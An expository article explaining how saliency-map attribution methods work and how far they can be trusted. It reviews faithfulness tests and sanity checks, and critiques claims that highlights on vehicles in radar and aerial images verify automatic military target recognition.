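# Unfaithful saliency maps and the verification of military targets

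## How a saliency map is made and shown

A saliency map is an overlay that scores each pixel or region of an image by its supposed importance to the output of a classifier, the software that labels the image. Computer-vision researchers began making these maps because a neural network contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network labels one photograph "dog" and another "cat". The maps are now also shown to the person who must act on the label. In a military setting, that person may be an operator of automatic target recognition (ATR), software that labels objects in sensor data as types of target, and the map may highlight a vehicle.

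Researchers call a saliency map faithful to the degree that it shows what the classifier used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Tests since 2018 have found that some popular kinds of map are plausible but not faithful. Understanding those tests requires knowing which numbers a map contains and how they are turned into the image on the screen.

### Classifiers and detectors

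A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. An image classifier takes this grid and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a neural network of this kind as a chain of layers,

$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m,$$

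where each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ a list of offsets and $\phi$ a simple non-linear function. The usual $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional network, the type for which researchers designed many of the methods below, small filters slide across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern turns up, and the last layers combine the feature maps into scores.

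Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels that people gave to a large set of example images. Because training optimizes only for this agreement, a car classifier may come to depend on the highway behind the car, which is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't cause it (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

A final step called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$. Scores of 2 and 0 for two labels become 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities always add to one, so a classifier with only the labels "tank" and "truck" will divide the whole probability between them even for a photograph of a cow.

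A detector can find any number of objects in a scene, and it outputs a box, a label and a score for each. An attribution method, the procedure that computes a saliency map, needs a single number to explain, so the user must first pick one box and one label.

### Optical and radar images of vehicles

An optical camera records the light a scene reflects. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along the flight path into one picture. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists SAR's attractions for military use, which are that it works by day and night, in almost any weather, and at long range. Its drawback is that transmitting gives away the radar's position.

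A SAR image looks quite unlike a photograph. Brightness shows the strength of the radar echo, and corners and flat plates return the strongest echoes, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points. The beam arrives at a slant and the vehicle blocks it from the ground behind, which leaves a dark shadow whose shape depends on the vehicle's height and outline. Clutter, the speckled return from soil, grass and trees, surrounds both. An untrained person can see whether a highlight on a photograph is on the turret, but on a SAR image they can usually tell at most whether it is on the bright patch, the shadow or the clutter.

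Most published work on SAR target recognition uses the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset. Its images measure 128 by 128 pixels and show each vehicle from every side in one-degree steps. The resolution is one foot, so a vehicle seven metres long spans about 23 resolution cells. In the standard set-up, researchers train a model on ten types of vehicle, among them the T-72 tank and a bulldozer, seen from 17 degrees above the horizontal, and test it on the same types seen from 15 degrees.

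### Attribution methods

An attribution method takes a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ and returns a number for every pixel. The classifier's score alone does not determine these numbers, as Wang and colleagues note, because one score must be divided among as many unknowns as there are pixels. Every method therefore adds assumptions, which affect what its numbers mean.

The gradient is the simplest case. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the network near the given image $I_0$ by a linear function, whose coefficients are the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels:

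$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Software computes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel in a single backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels. The aim is to find the pixels where the smallest change would affect the score most.

Take an "image" of two pixels with the values 1 and 2, and a classifier whose score is $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. The score is 5. A small increase in the first pixel raises it three times as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by the same amount, so the gradient is (3, 1). Gradient times input,

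$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

multiplies each slope by the pixel's value: 3 × 1 and 1 × 2, or (3, 2). Here the question is how much each pixel contributed to the score, and the two numbers do add up to 5. Neither map is wrong. The second pixel matters a third as much as the first if one asks about sensitivity, and two thirds as much if one asks about contribution. For a real network, which is not linear, the products in general no longer add up to the score.

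Slopes have a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between 0 and 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual one:

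$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt,$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the slope of the score for pixel $i$ at the mixed image $(1-t)\,x' + t\,x$, a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. With a baseline of 0 the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The method divides up the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline, and the attributions always add up to that difference, a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as baseline, a choice that later work identified as a source of error.

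Integrated gradients multiplies its integral by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution whatever the gradients are. Gradient times input likewise gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero. If a SAR image enters the network with black as zero and the baseline is also black, both methods will give next to no attribution to the shadow behind a vehicle, even if the score depends heavily on it.

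Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. At each ReLU, let $z$ be the value that entered on the way forward and $R^{l+1}$ the signal that returns from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes this signal on if $z$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive:

$$R^{l} = R^{l+1}\ \text{ if } z>0 \text{ and } R^{l+1}>0,\ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Guided backpropagation is meant to show which pixels raise the score through positive links alone. It produces a crisp drawing of edges but cannot show evidence against a label. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that its maps for the labels "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a photograph containing both animals. It is also the best-known example of a method whose maps hardly depend on the trained weights.

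Grad-CAM, which that paper introduced, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For a label $c$ with score $y^c$ and feature maps $A^k$ of $Z$ cells each, it computes

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The first formula averages the slopes over a feature map to give the whole map one weight. The second adds the weighted maps together and sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM therefore shows the broad regions where the features that raise this label's score are active. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, $L^c$ has 14 by 14 cells, and software then stretches it to the size of the image, which gives the highlight its soft outline. For an input 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The same architecture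 applied to a 128-pixel MSTAR image would yield an 8 by 8 grid, or 64 numbers for vehicle, shadow and clutter together.

Other methods leave the slopes alone and remove parts of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the image and recorded what happened to the classifier's output. For a region $R$ the importance under this method, occlusion, is

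$$a_R = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered}),$$

which says how far the score falls when the region disappears. The user has to choose the size of the cover and its fill value, such as black, blur or noise.

Covering one patch at a time misses cues that can stand in for each other, since the score hardly moves while one of them remains. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts at once and at random. Their program draws $N$ small grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them into soft-edged masks $M_i$, shifts each by a random number of pixels, multiplies the image by each mask and runs the classifier on every result. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

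$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar m},$$

where $s_i$ is the classifier's score for the copy under mask $M_i$ and $\bar m$ is the value that a mask has on average. Apart from the soft edges of the masks, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sets out, this is the mean score over the masked copies in which the pixel stays visible. RISE needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, ranks as its main advantage. It would work on a commercial or classified system whose weights the user cannot inspect.

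Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for $d$ features, with $N$ now the set of all features and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

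The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in the score when feature $i$ is added, over all orders. Exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations and becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so programs for images sample a few of the orders or treat patches of pixels as single features.

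Readers can compare most of these methods by hand on the two-pixel classifier. In the table, black (zero) is the baseline or fill value for every method that needs one, and RISE keeps each pixel with probability one half.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 3 | 2 |
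| Shapley values | 3 | 2 |
| RISE | 4 | 3.5 |

Grad-CAM is not in the table because the toy classifier has no convolutional layer. The four methods that measure contribution agree because in a linear function no pixel's effect depends on another's. The RISE values are mean scores, not differences, so a third pixel with no influence on $f$ would get 2.5 from RISE and zero from every other method in the table.

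### From numbers to colours

A saliency map explains one label, which someone has to choose before the map is shown. Simonyan and colleagues used the label with the highest score, but a map can be made for any label on the list. Petsiuk and colleagues made two maps for a photograph of a flock that a classifier had labelled partly "sheep" and partly "cow". The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, while the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. An operator who sees only the map for "T-72" does not learn which parts of the image supported the label with the second-highest score.

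The map also depends on whether it explains the score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues took the score before softmax, while Petsiuk and colleagues used probabilities. The slopes are related by

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\Big).$$

If a patch of the image raises the scores of all vehicle types equally, a gradient map of the "T-72" score will highlight it, but a gradient map of the "T-72" probability will leave it blank.

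A saliency map can also keep or discard the sign of its values. If the toy classifier were $3x_1 - x_2$, its gradient would be (3, −1), and a map of absolute values would look the same as the one for $3x_1 + x_2$. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign when they examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease, showing positive values in green and negative values in red. The edges of the lesions came out positive and the interiors negative. Absolute values would have merged the two into one solid highlight over the lesion, and Grad-CAM's rule of dropping negative values would have left a ring.

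Raw gradient maps look grainy, so many programs smooth them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose outputs are averaged over noisy copies of the input. Some programs average the absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any such smoothed classifier. Either way, the smoothed map describes something other than the classifier that produced the label.

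Normalisation fits the numbers to the colour scale, commonly by setting the smallest value in the image to 0 and the largest to 1. In the table above, this turns (3, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3.5) all into (1, 0), which erases the differences between the methods. It also removes the size of the effect. Dividing the toy classifier's output by a hundred leaves the normalised map unchanged, so full red marks only the highest value in that image.

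A threshold then hides the low values. With a threshold at half the maximum, the gradient map of the toy image shows one pixel and the map of gradient times input shows both. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted to outline objects, took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object. A threshold set as a percentage of pixels marks the same share of every image, even one in which no region stands out.

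Colours follow no fixed convention either. In a single figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for a high score for the label in Grad-CAM maps, and blue for evidence for the label in occlusion maps. Another common way to display attributions is to multiply the photograph by them, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for everyday objects. Dark parts of the picture then stay dark however large their attributions, and on a radar image these parts would again include the shadow.

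## Faithful maps and plausible maps

An operator looking at a saliency map can see whether the highlight covers the vehicle, but not whether the highlighted pixels drove the classifier's score. The operator can thus judge the map's plausibility but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction for software that processes text in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally well to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a demanding standard for saliency maps, requiring a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

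Either property can occur without the other. The table shows the possible cases for a classifier that labels an image "T-72".

| | Highlight on the vehicle | Highlight on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier used the vehicle | faithful and plausible | neither |
| Classifier used the ground | plausible, not faithful | faithful, not plausible |

The operator can see the column but needs to know the row.

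*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a neat map that did poorly on a measure of faithfulness. The paper compares maps made with Grad-CAM and a later variant, Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ highlights fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM highlights spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. When the researchers kept only the pixels inside the Grad-CAM++ highlight, the network's confidence in its label fell by 97.4% on average. The network had evidently used context that the neater map left out, although the masking itself may have caused part of the fall, since the network never saw such heavily masked pictures in training.

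Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human annotations cannot set the standard either, since they record what the model ought to use. Even if people made better decisions after seeing the maps, that would not prove the maps were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map for a text classifier that marks random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, although the marked words had nothing to do with the output. The example is hypothetical, but any correlation between how good the maps look and how often the model is right would have the same effect.

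They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. They therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful outright.

### The operator's reasoning in four steps

An operator who sees a box with the label "T-72" and a highlight on the vehicle may reason as follows:

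1. The map reports what the classifier used.
2. The map lies on the vehicle, so the classifier used the vehicle.
3. The classifier used the vehicle, so this label is right.
4. The label is right, so the operator may attack the object.

The operator can check on the screen only that the map lies on the vehicle. Step 1 is the claim that the map is faithful, and step 2 depends on it. Even with a faithful map, step 2 can fail if the map is coarse, because a single Grad-CAM cell may cover part of the vehicle and a strip of ground beside it. Step 3 can fail because a classifier can rely on the hull and turret and still mistake one type of tank for another. Step 4 can fail because a vehicle's type does not determine whose it is or what its crew is doing. A T-72 may belong to an ally, or its crew may be surrendering. Armed forces therefore require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty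 that the object of an attack is a legitimate target.

### A tool that paints the detector's box

A program could fill the box a detector has drawn with red and display the result as an explanation. The highlight would always fall on the detected object, but it would show only the position of the box, which was already on the screen. If one detector had learned to respond to turrets and another to the track marks around the tanks in its training images, and both drew the same box around the same tank, the program would produce the same map for both. An operator who trusted the map would conclude that both detectors had used the tank, and would be wrong about the second.

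Attribution methods run the classifier, but some produce maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. Poppi and colleagues deliberately built an absurdly wrong map, Fake-CAM, and showed that it could beat leading methods on existing faithfulness scores, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

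### Localisation scores

Researchers often grade maps by comparing them with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box, and a method's accuracy is its share of hits. Some versions forgive near misses: *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used a tolerance of 15 pixels. An energy-based version, which Wang and colleagues include in their review, divides the sum of the map's values inside the box by the sum over the whole image. Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the pixels above a threshold $\tau$. If $A_\tau$ is the set of these pixels and $G$ the human outline,

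$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two do not touch.

The box-painting program would get a perfect score on all of these measures whenever the detector's box matched the human one. The scores assume that a map for a label should overlap the region that a person marked for that label, so they measure plausibility. A faithful map of a classifier that relies on the ground would fail the pointing game. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that such misses may be the most instructive results, because they suggest that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with an "Alteration Game", which measures whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier, regardless of what a person would have chosen. A map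 that scores badly on the pointing game but well on the Alteration Game suggests that the classifier uses an effective but unexpected cue.

A localisation score also means little without a chance level. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, compared maps for classifiers of breast X-rays with what an uninformative map would achieve. If the object covers a share $\pi$ of the area and receives a share $E$ of the saliency, then the saliency per pixel on the object, relative to the rest, is

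$$\frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}.$$

A vehicle that covers 4% of the image and receives 20% of the saliency gets (0.20/0.04)/(0.80/0.96) = 6 times as much per pixel as its surroundings, although 20% alone sounds low. Guessing from where objects usually are can beat chance without any classifier. Jaheen cites a finding that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers. Similarly, in MSTAR the vehicle sits in the middle of every image, so a dot at the centre would score a hit on nearly every image in the pointing game.

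A map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else, so Jaheen tested reliance separately. The test fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, records how far the classifier's score falls, and subtracts the average fall for patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of lesions in breasts with little dense tissue and 44% in dense breasts. Differences in lesion type explained much of this gap, but the fill-in test also showed that the classifiers relied less on the lesions in dense breasts. Maps can therefore score worse because of the classifier rather than the attribution method.

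IoU also depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. The table gives the IoU of five of them at three thresholds. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, and LIME switches patches of the image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
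|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first without any change in its own score, because the other methods' scores fall below it. Aksoy describes the effect as a change in rankings of over 200 percentage points, which overstates it. That figure is the change in one method's score relative to its own threshold-free score, and that method, plain Integrated Gradients, came last at every threshold in the table. Aksoy proposes taking the area under the IoU curve over 19 thresholds, which removes the arbitrary choice of threshold but still scores the map against a human outline.

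Larger networks do not reliably produce better-placed maps either. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five attribution methods to 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights, using photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. In 90 comparisons of different sizes of the same kind of network, the largest had the best maps in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference.

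Most of the networks distinguished patients with collapsed lungs from healthy ones fairly well on X-rays, but only 1 to 3% of the highest-ranked pixels fell inside the experts' outlines. The outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so random pixels would have done about as well. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outlines. The networks may instead have used the right part of the lung, and the maps failed to show it. A localisation score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

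### Published claims about highlights on targets

Papers on military and radar imagery nevertheless treat a highlight on the target as evidence of a reliable model or a good map. Bae and Lee (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence models for enhancing classification reliability of ground weapon systems*, compared 35 networks on a public collection of images of military vehicles. They chose MobileNet, which scored 92% on F1, a measure that counts both missed objects and false alarms. According to their abstract, Grad-CAM gave insight into the model's decisions and "verified its reliability". This infers correct labels directly from a map, covering steps 1 to 3 at once. The abstract also mentions wrong labels for images where the target was hidden or absent, and Grad-CAM would have produced highlights for these errors too.

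*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef et al., 2026) describes Digital Shield, a system that gives operators saliency maps for checking individual detections. The system runs a detector on aerial images at 35 frames per second and computes approximate Shapley values for the map only when a detection has a high-priority label such as "military_tank", its score is in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or the operator requests them. Al-Omari and colleagues write that detectors often mistake shadows for trucks in bright desert light, and that the map lets the operator confirm that a detection was based on the vehicle's chassis, or dismiss the alert if the map highlights irrelevant cues.

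Al-Omari and colleagues did not test whether this works. They do not score the quality of the maps, and they leave any study of operators to future work. Such a study would measure how useful the maps are, which, as the fictional heat map illustrates, is not the same as how faithful they are. The paper describes one example in which the attributions fall on the object and not the background, but the picture's caption mentions only boxes and confidence scores. An unfaithful map that highlights the chassis could lead the operator to accept a false alarm, and one that highlights the shadow could lead the operator to dismiss a real tank.

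They also expect the maps to highlight features that distinguish hostile vehicles from friendly ones, such as antennas and turret shapes. But none of the detector's twelve labels marks a vehicle as hostile or friendly, so the detector has no "hostile" score for a map to explain.

In *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) used MSTAR to test the effect of adding attention modules, extra layers that strengthen some features and weaken others, to a network called ResNet-18. They compared Grad-CAM maps for four sample images. The plain network's highlights lay outside the vehicle or on only parts of it, while the modified networks' highlights covered it, and the researchers concluded that attention makes the models more explainable. Average accuracy rose from 97.26% by 0.04 to 0.40 points, or one to ten more correct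 labels on 2,425 test images, but the plain network's accuracy varied by 0.35 points between its three runs. The gain was larger under added noise, up to 1.3 points.

By the researchers' reading of the maps, the plain network recognised 97% of the vehicles while drawing on seemingly random parts of the picture. Either the network relied on the background clutter or Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Testing the network with the vehicle covered, and then with the clutter covered, would have helped to tell these apart, but Fein-Ashley and colleagues report no such test. The maps are also very coarse. By its last convolutional layer, a standard ResNet-18 has reduced a 128-by-128-pixel image to 4 by 4 cells, too few to separate a turret from a hull.

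Researchers disagree about what a good highlight looks like. Fein-Ashley and colleagues consider the shadow a crucial part of the image and approve of a highlight there, whereas Al-Omari and colleagues treat it as a false cue. Both may be right about their own sensor, because the position of the radar determines the shadow in a SAR image, while shadows in a photograph move with the sun.

Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, argue for inspecting maps anyway. They imagine two aircraft detectors with similar test results, one of which responds to wings and engines and the other to the aircraft's shadow. The second will fail when the shadow disappears, and maps might reveal this when test results do not. Hu and colleagues also computed maps for two real detectors of people and vehicles in drone images. One detector's maps centred on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other's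 on their torsos, but the researchers did not test whether this difference affected the detectors' errors. They warn that maps can mislead and may not reflect the model. On this view, an unexpected highlight gives a developer a reason to run an experiment.

In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft in satellite radar images, and compared six attribution methods by eye on 14 images. Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some of them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the "unique imaging mechanism of SAR" and propose a method, MS-CAM, whose highlights cover the targets almost completely. They do not consider whether Grad-CAM highlighted the background because the network used it, and they report no experiment that could rule this out.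 This is a serious possibility, because classifiers trained on MSTAR rely measurably on clutter, and here the surrounding water or concrete alone might separate the ships from the aircraft.

MS-CAM could hide such reliance. It weights the feature maps much as Grad-CAM does, but it also multiplies them by the brightness of the input image. Suppose a spot on a ship has brightness 0.9 and a feature value of 0.3, and a spot on the dark water has brightness 0.1 and a feature value of 0.9. The feature value is three times higher on the water, but after multiplication the ship scores 0.27 and the water 0.09, so the map highlights the ship. In radar images, where targets are usually brighter than their surroundings, the multiplication moves the highlight towards the target regardless of what the network used, much as the box-painting program does. A version of Jaheen's fill-in test would check directly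 what the network relies on by replacing the ship with water, then replacing the water around the ship with water from another image, and recording which change alters the label.

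## Does the map depend on the trained weights?

A classifier stores what it learns in its weights, so a map that shows what the classifier used must change when someone destroys those weights. To test this, an evaluator runs the attribution method on the trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers, runs the method again on the same image, and compares the two maps. If they match, the operator would have seen the same highlight from an untrained network. The test doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like, so it needs no human outline.

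Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this experiment, the model randomization test, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, along with a second test that shuffles the training labels. They called both tests sanity checks because passing them is only a minimum requirement. For the linear classifier $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient map is the weights, (3, 1), so new weights give a new map. In a network with many layers, the effect of new weights on the map has to be found by experiment.

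### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In cascading randomization, they randomized the weights one block after another, starting at the layer that outputs the scores and working down towards the image, and computed a new map at each stage. After 17 stages, Inception v3 had no learned weights left. In independent randomization, they randomized the weights of a single layer and left the others as trained, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

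Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels in each map by attribution and compare the two orders, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One used the signed attributions and the other their absolute values, and the results can differ greatly. For example, if a map of four pixels changes from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (4, 3, −2, −1), the absolute values stay the same, so their rank correlation is 1, but the signed rank correlation is only 0.2. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise for 50 images, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of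 zero.

The gradient map changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation maps did not visibly change in any of the networks, however many layers were randomized, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures with the trained weights and with completely random ones.

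Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. A viewer could still make out the bird in the image after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps' information about the weights was in the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who showed that the method passes the cascading test if signed maps are compared. The reply is a weaker defense of programs that display absolute values in shades of red, because they remove the part of the map that distinguished the trained network from the random one.

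Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, because its maps changed as the weights did. But measured by SSIM on Inception v3, the maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed least. Grad-CAM's maps probably scored as similar because each is a small grid stretched to the size of the photograph. Two such maps are smooth almost everywhere, so their patches resemble each other even if the highlights are in different places. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the measure.

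### Random labels

In the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks on them until they got more than 95% of the training images right. The networks could do this only by memorising the individual images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. If a saliency map explains how a network trained on the correct labels connects images with labels, it should look different for a network that has learned no such connection.

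Gradient maps, with and without SmoothGrad, changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but the map of a zero still gave positive values to most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a viewer. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps, from a network trained on random labels, for legitimate explanations.

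The labels test covered only small networks on images of digits and clothing, each showing a single object on an empty background. This limits how far the result extends to photographs, but the conditions are close to those of a cropped radar image.

### How an untrained network draws the object

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector, which has no weights to train, with saliency maps of Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance. It was closest for Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also barely changed under randomization. Edges often coincide with what seems relevant to the label, since a bird classifier could sensibly use a bird's outline. A viewer who expects the network to use the bird will read the outline as confirmation.

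To show where the edges come from, they analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$. The filter slides over the image, a ReLU removes its negative outputs, and the score $l$ is the sum of what remains. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU lets the filter's output through and 0 elsewhere. The pixel values do not appear in the formula. The image enters only through the pattern of open and closed ReLUs around the pixel.

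Suppose an untrained filter is applied to a row of eight pixels, four dark and four bright, with values (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The filter multiplies each pixel by −2, its left neighbour by 1 and its right neighbour by 0.5, and adds the results. On the dark side, every output is 0 except at the fourth pixel, next to the boundary, where it is 0.5. On the bright side, the output is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 or lower, which the ReLU sets to 0. The gradient map is therefore (0, 0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which marks only the edge, even though the filter's weights were arbitrary. Other weights would give other values at the boundary, but uniform regions would still get uniform attributions, because all the ReLUs inside them are in the same state.

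In deeper networks, the ordinary gradient loses most of this regularity when the weights change, but Guided Backpropagation keeps it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation on a network with random weights partly recovers the input image. This happens because the method drops negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. In an ordinary backward pass, positive and negative signals cancel in a pattern that depends on the weights. When only positive signals remain, much less cancels, and the result depends mainly on which ReLUs the image has activated.

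Methods that multiply by the input reproduce the input image more directly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) explains that randomizing the weights turns the gradient into something like a random vector, and that an image multiplied by one random vector looks much like the same image multiplied by another. In an image of a digit, the dark background pixels are zero, so they stay blank and the strokes stand out.

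Gupta and Arora proposed a fix called competition for pixels. Their method computes a gradient-times-input map for every label, not just the winning one. A pixel with a positive value stays in the final map only if no other label gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. In a random network no label has an advantage, so they estimate that a pixel is removed with probability $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ labels. In a trained network the winning label's score is typically two to four times the others, and enough pixels remain to give a sensible map. On VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the competitive map went almost blank when they randomized any one layer.

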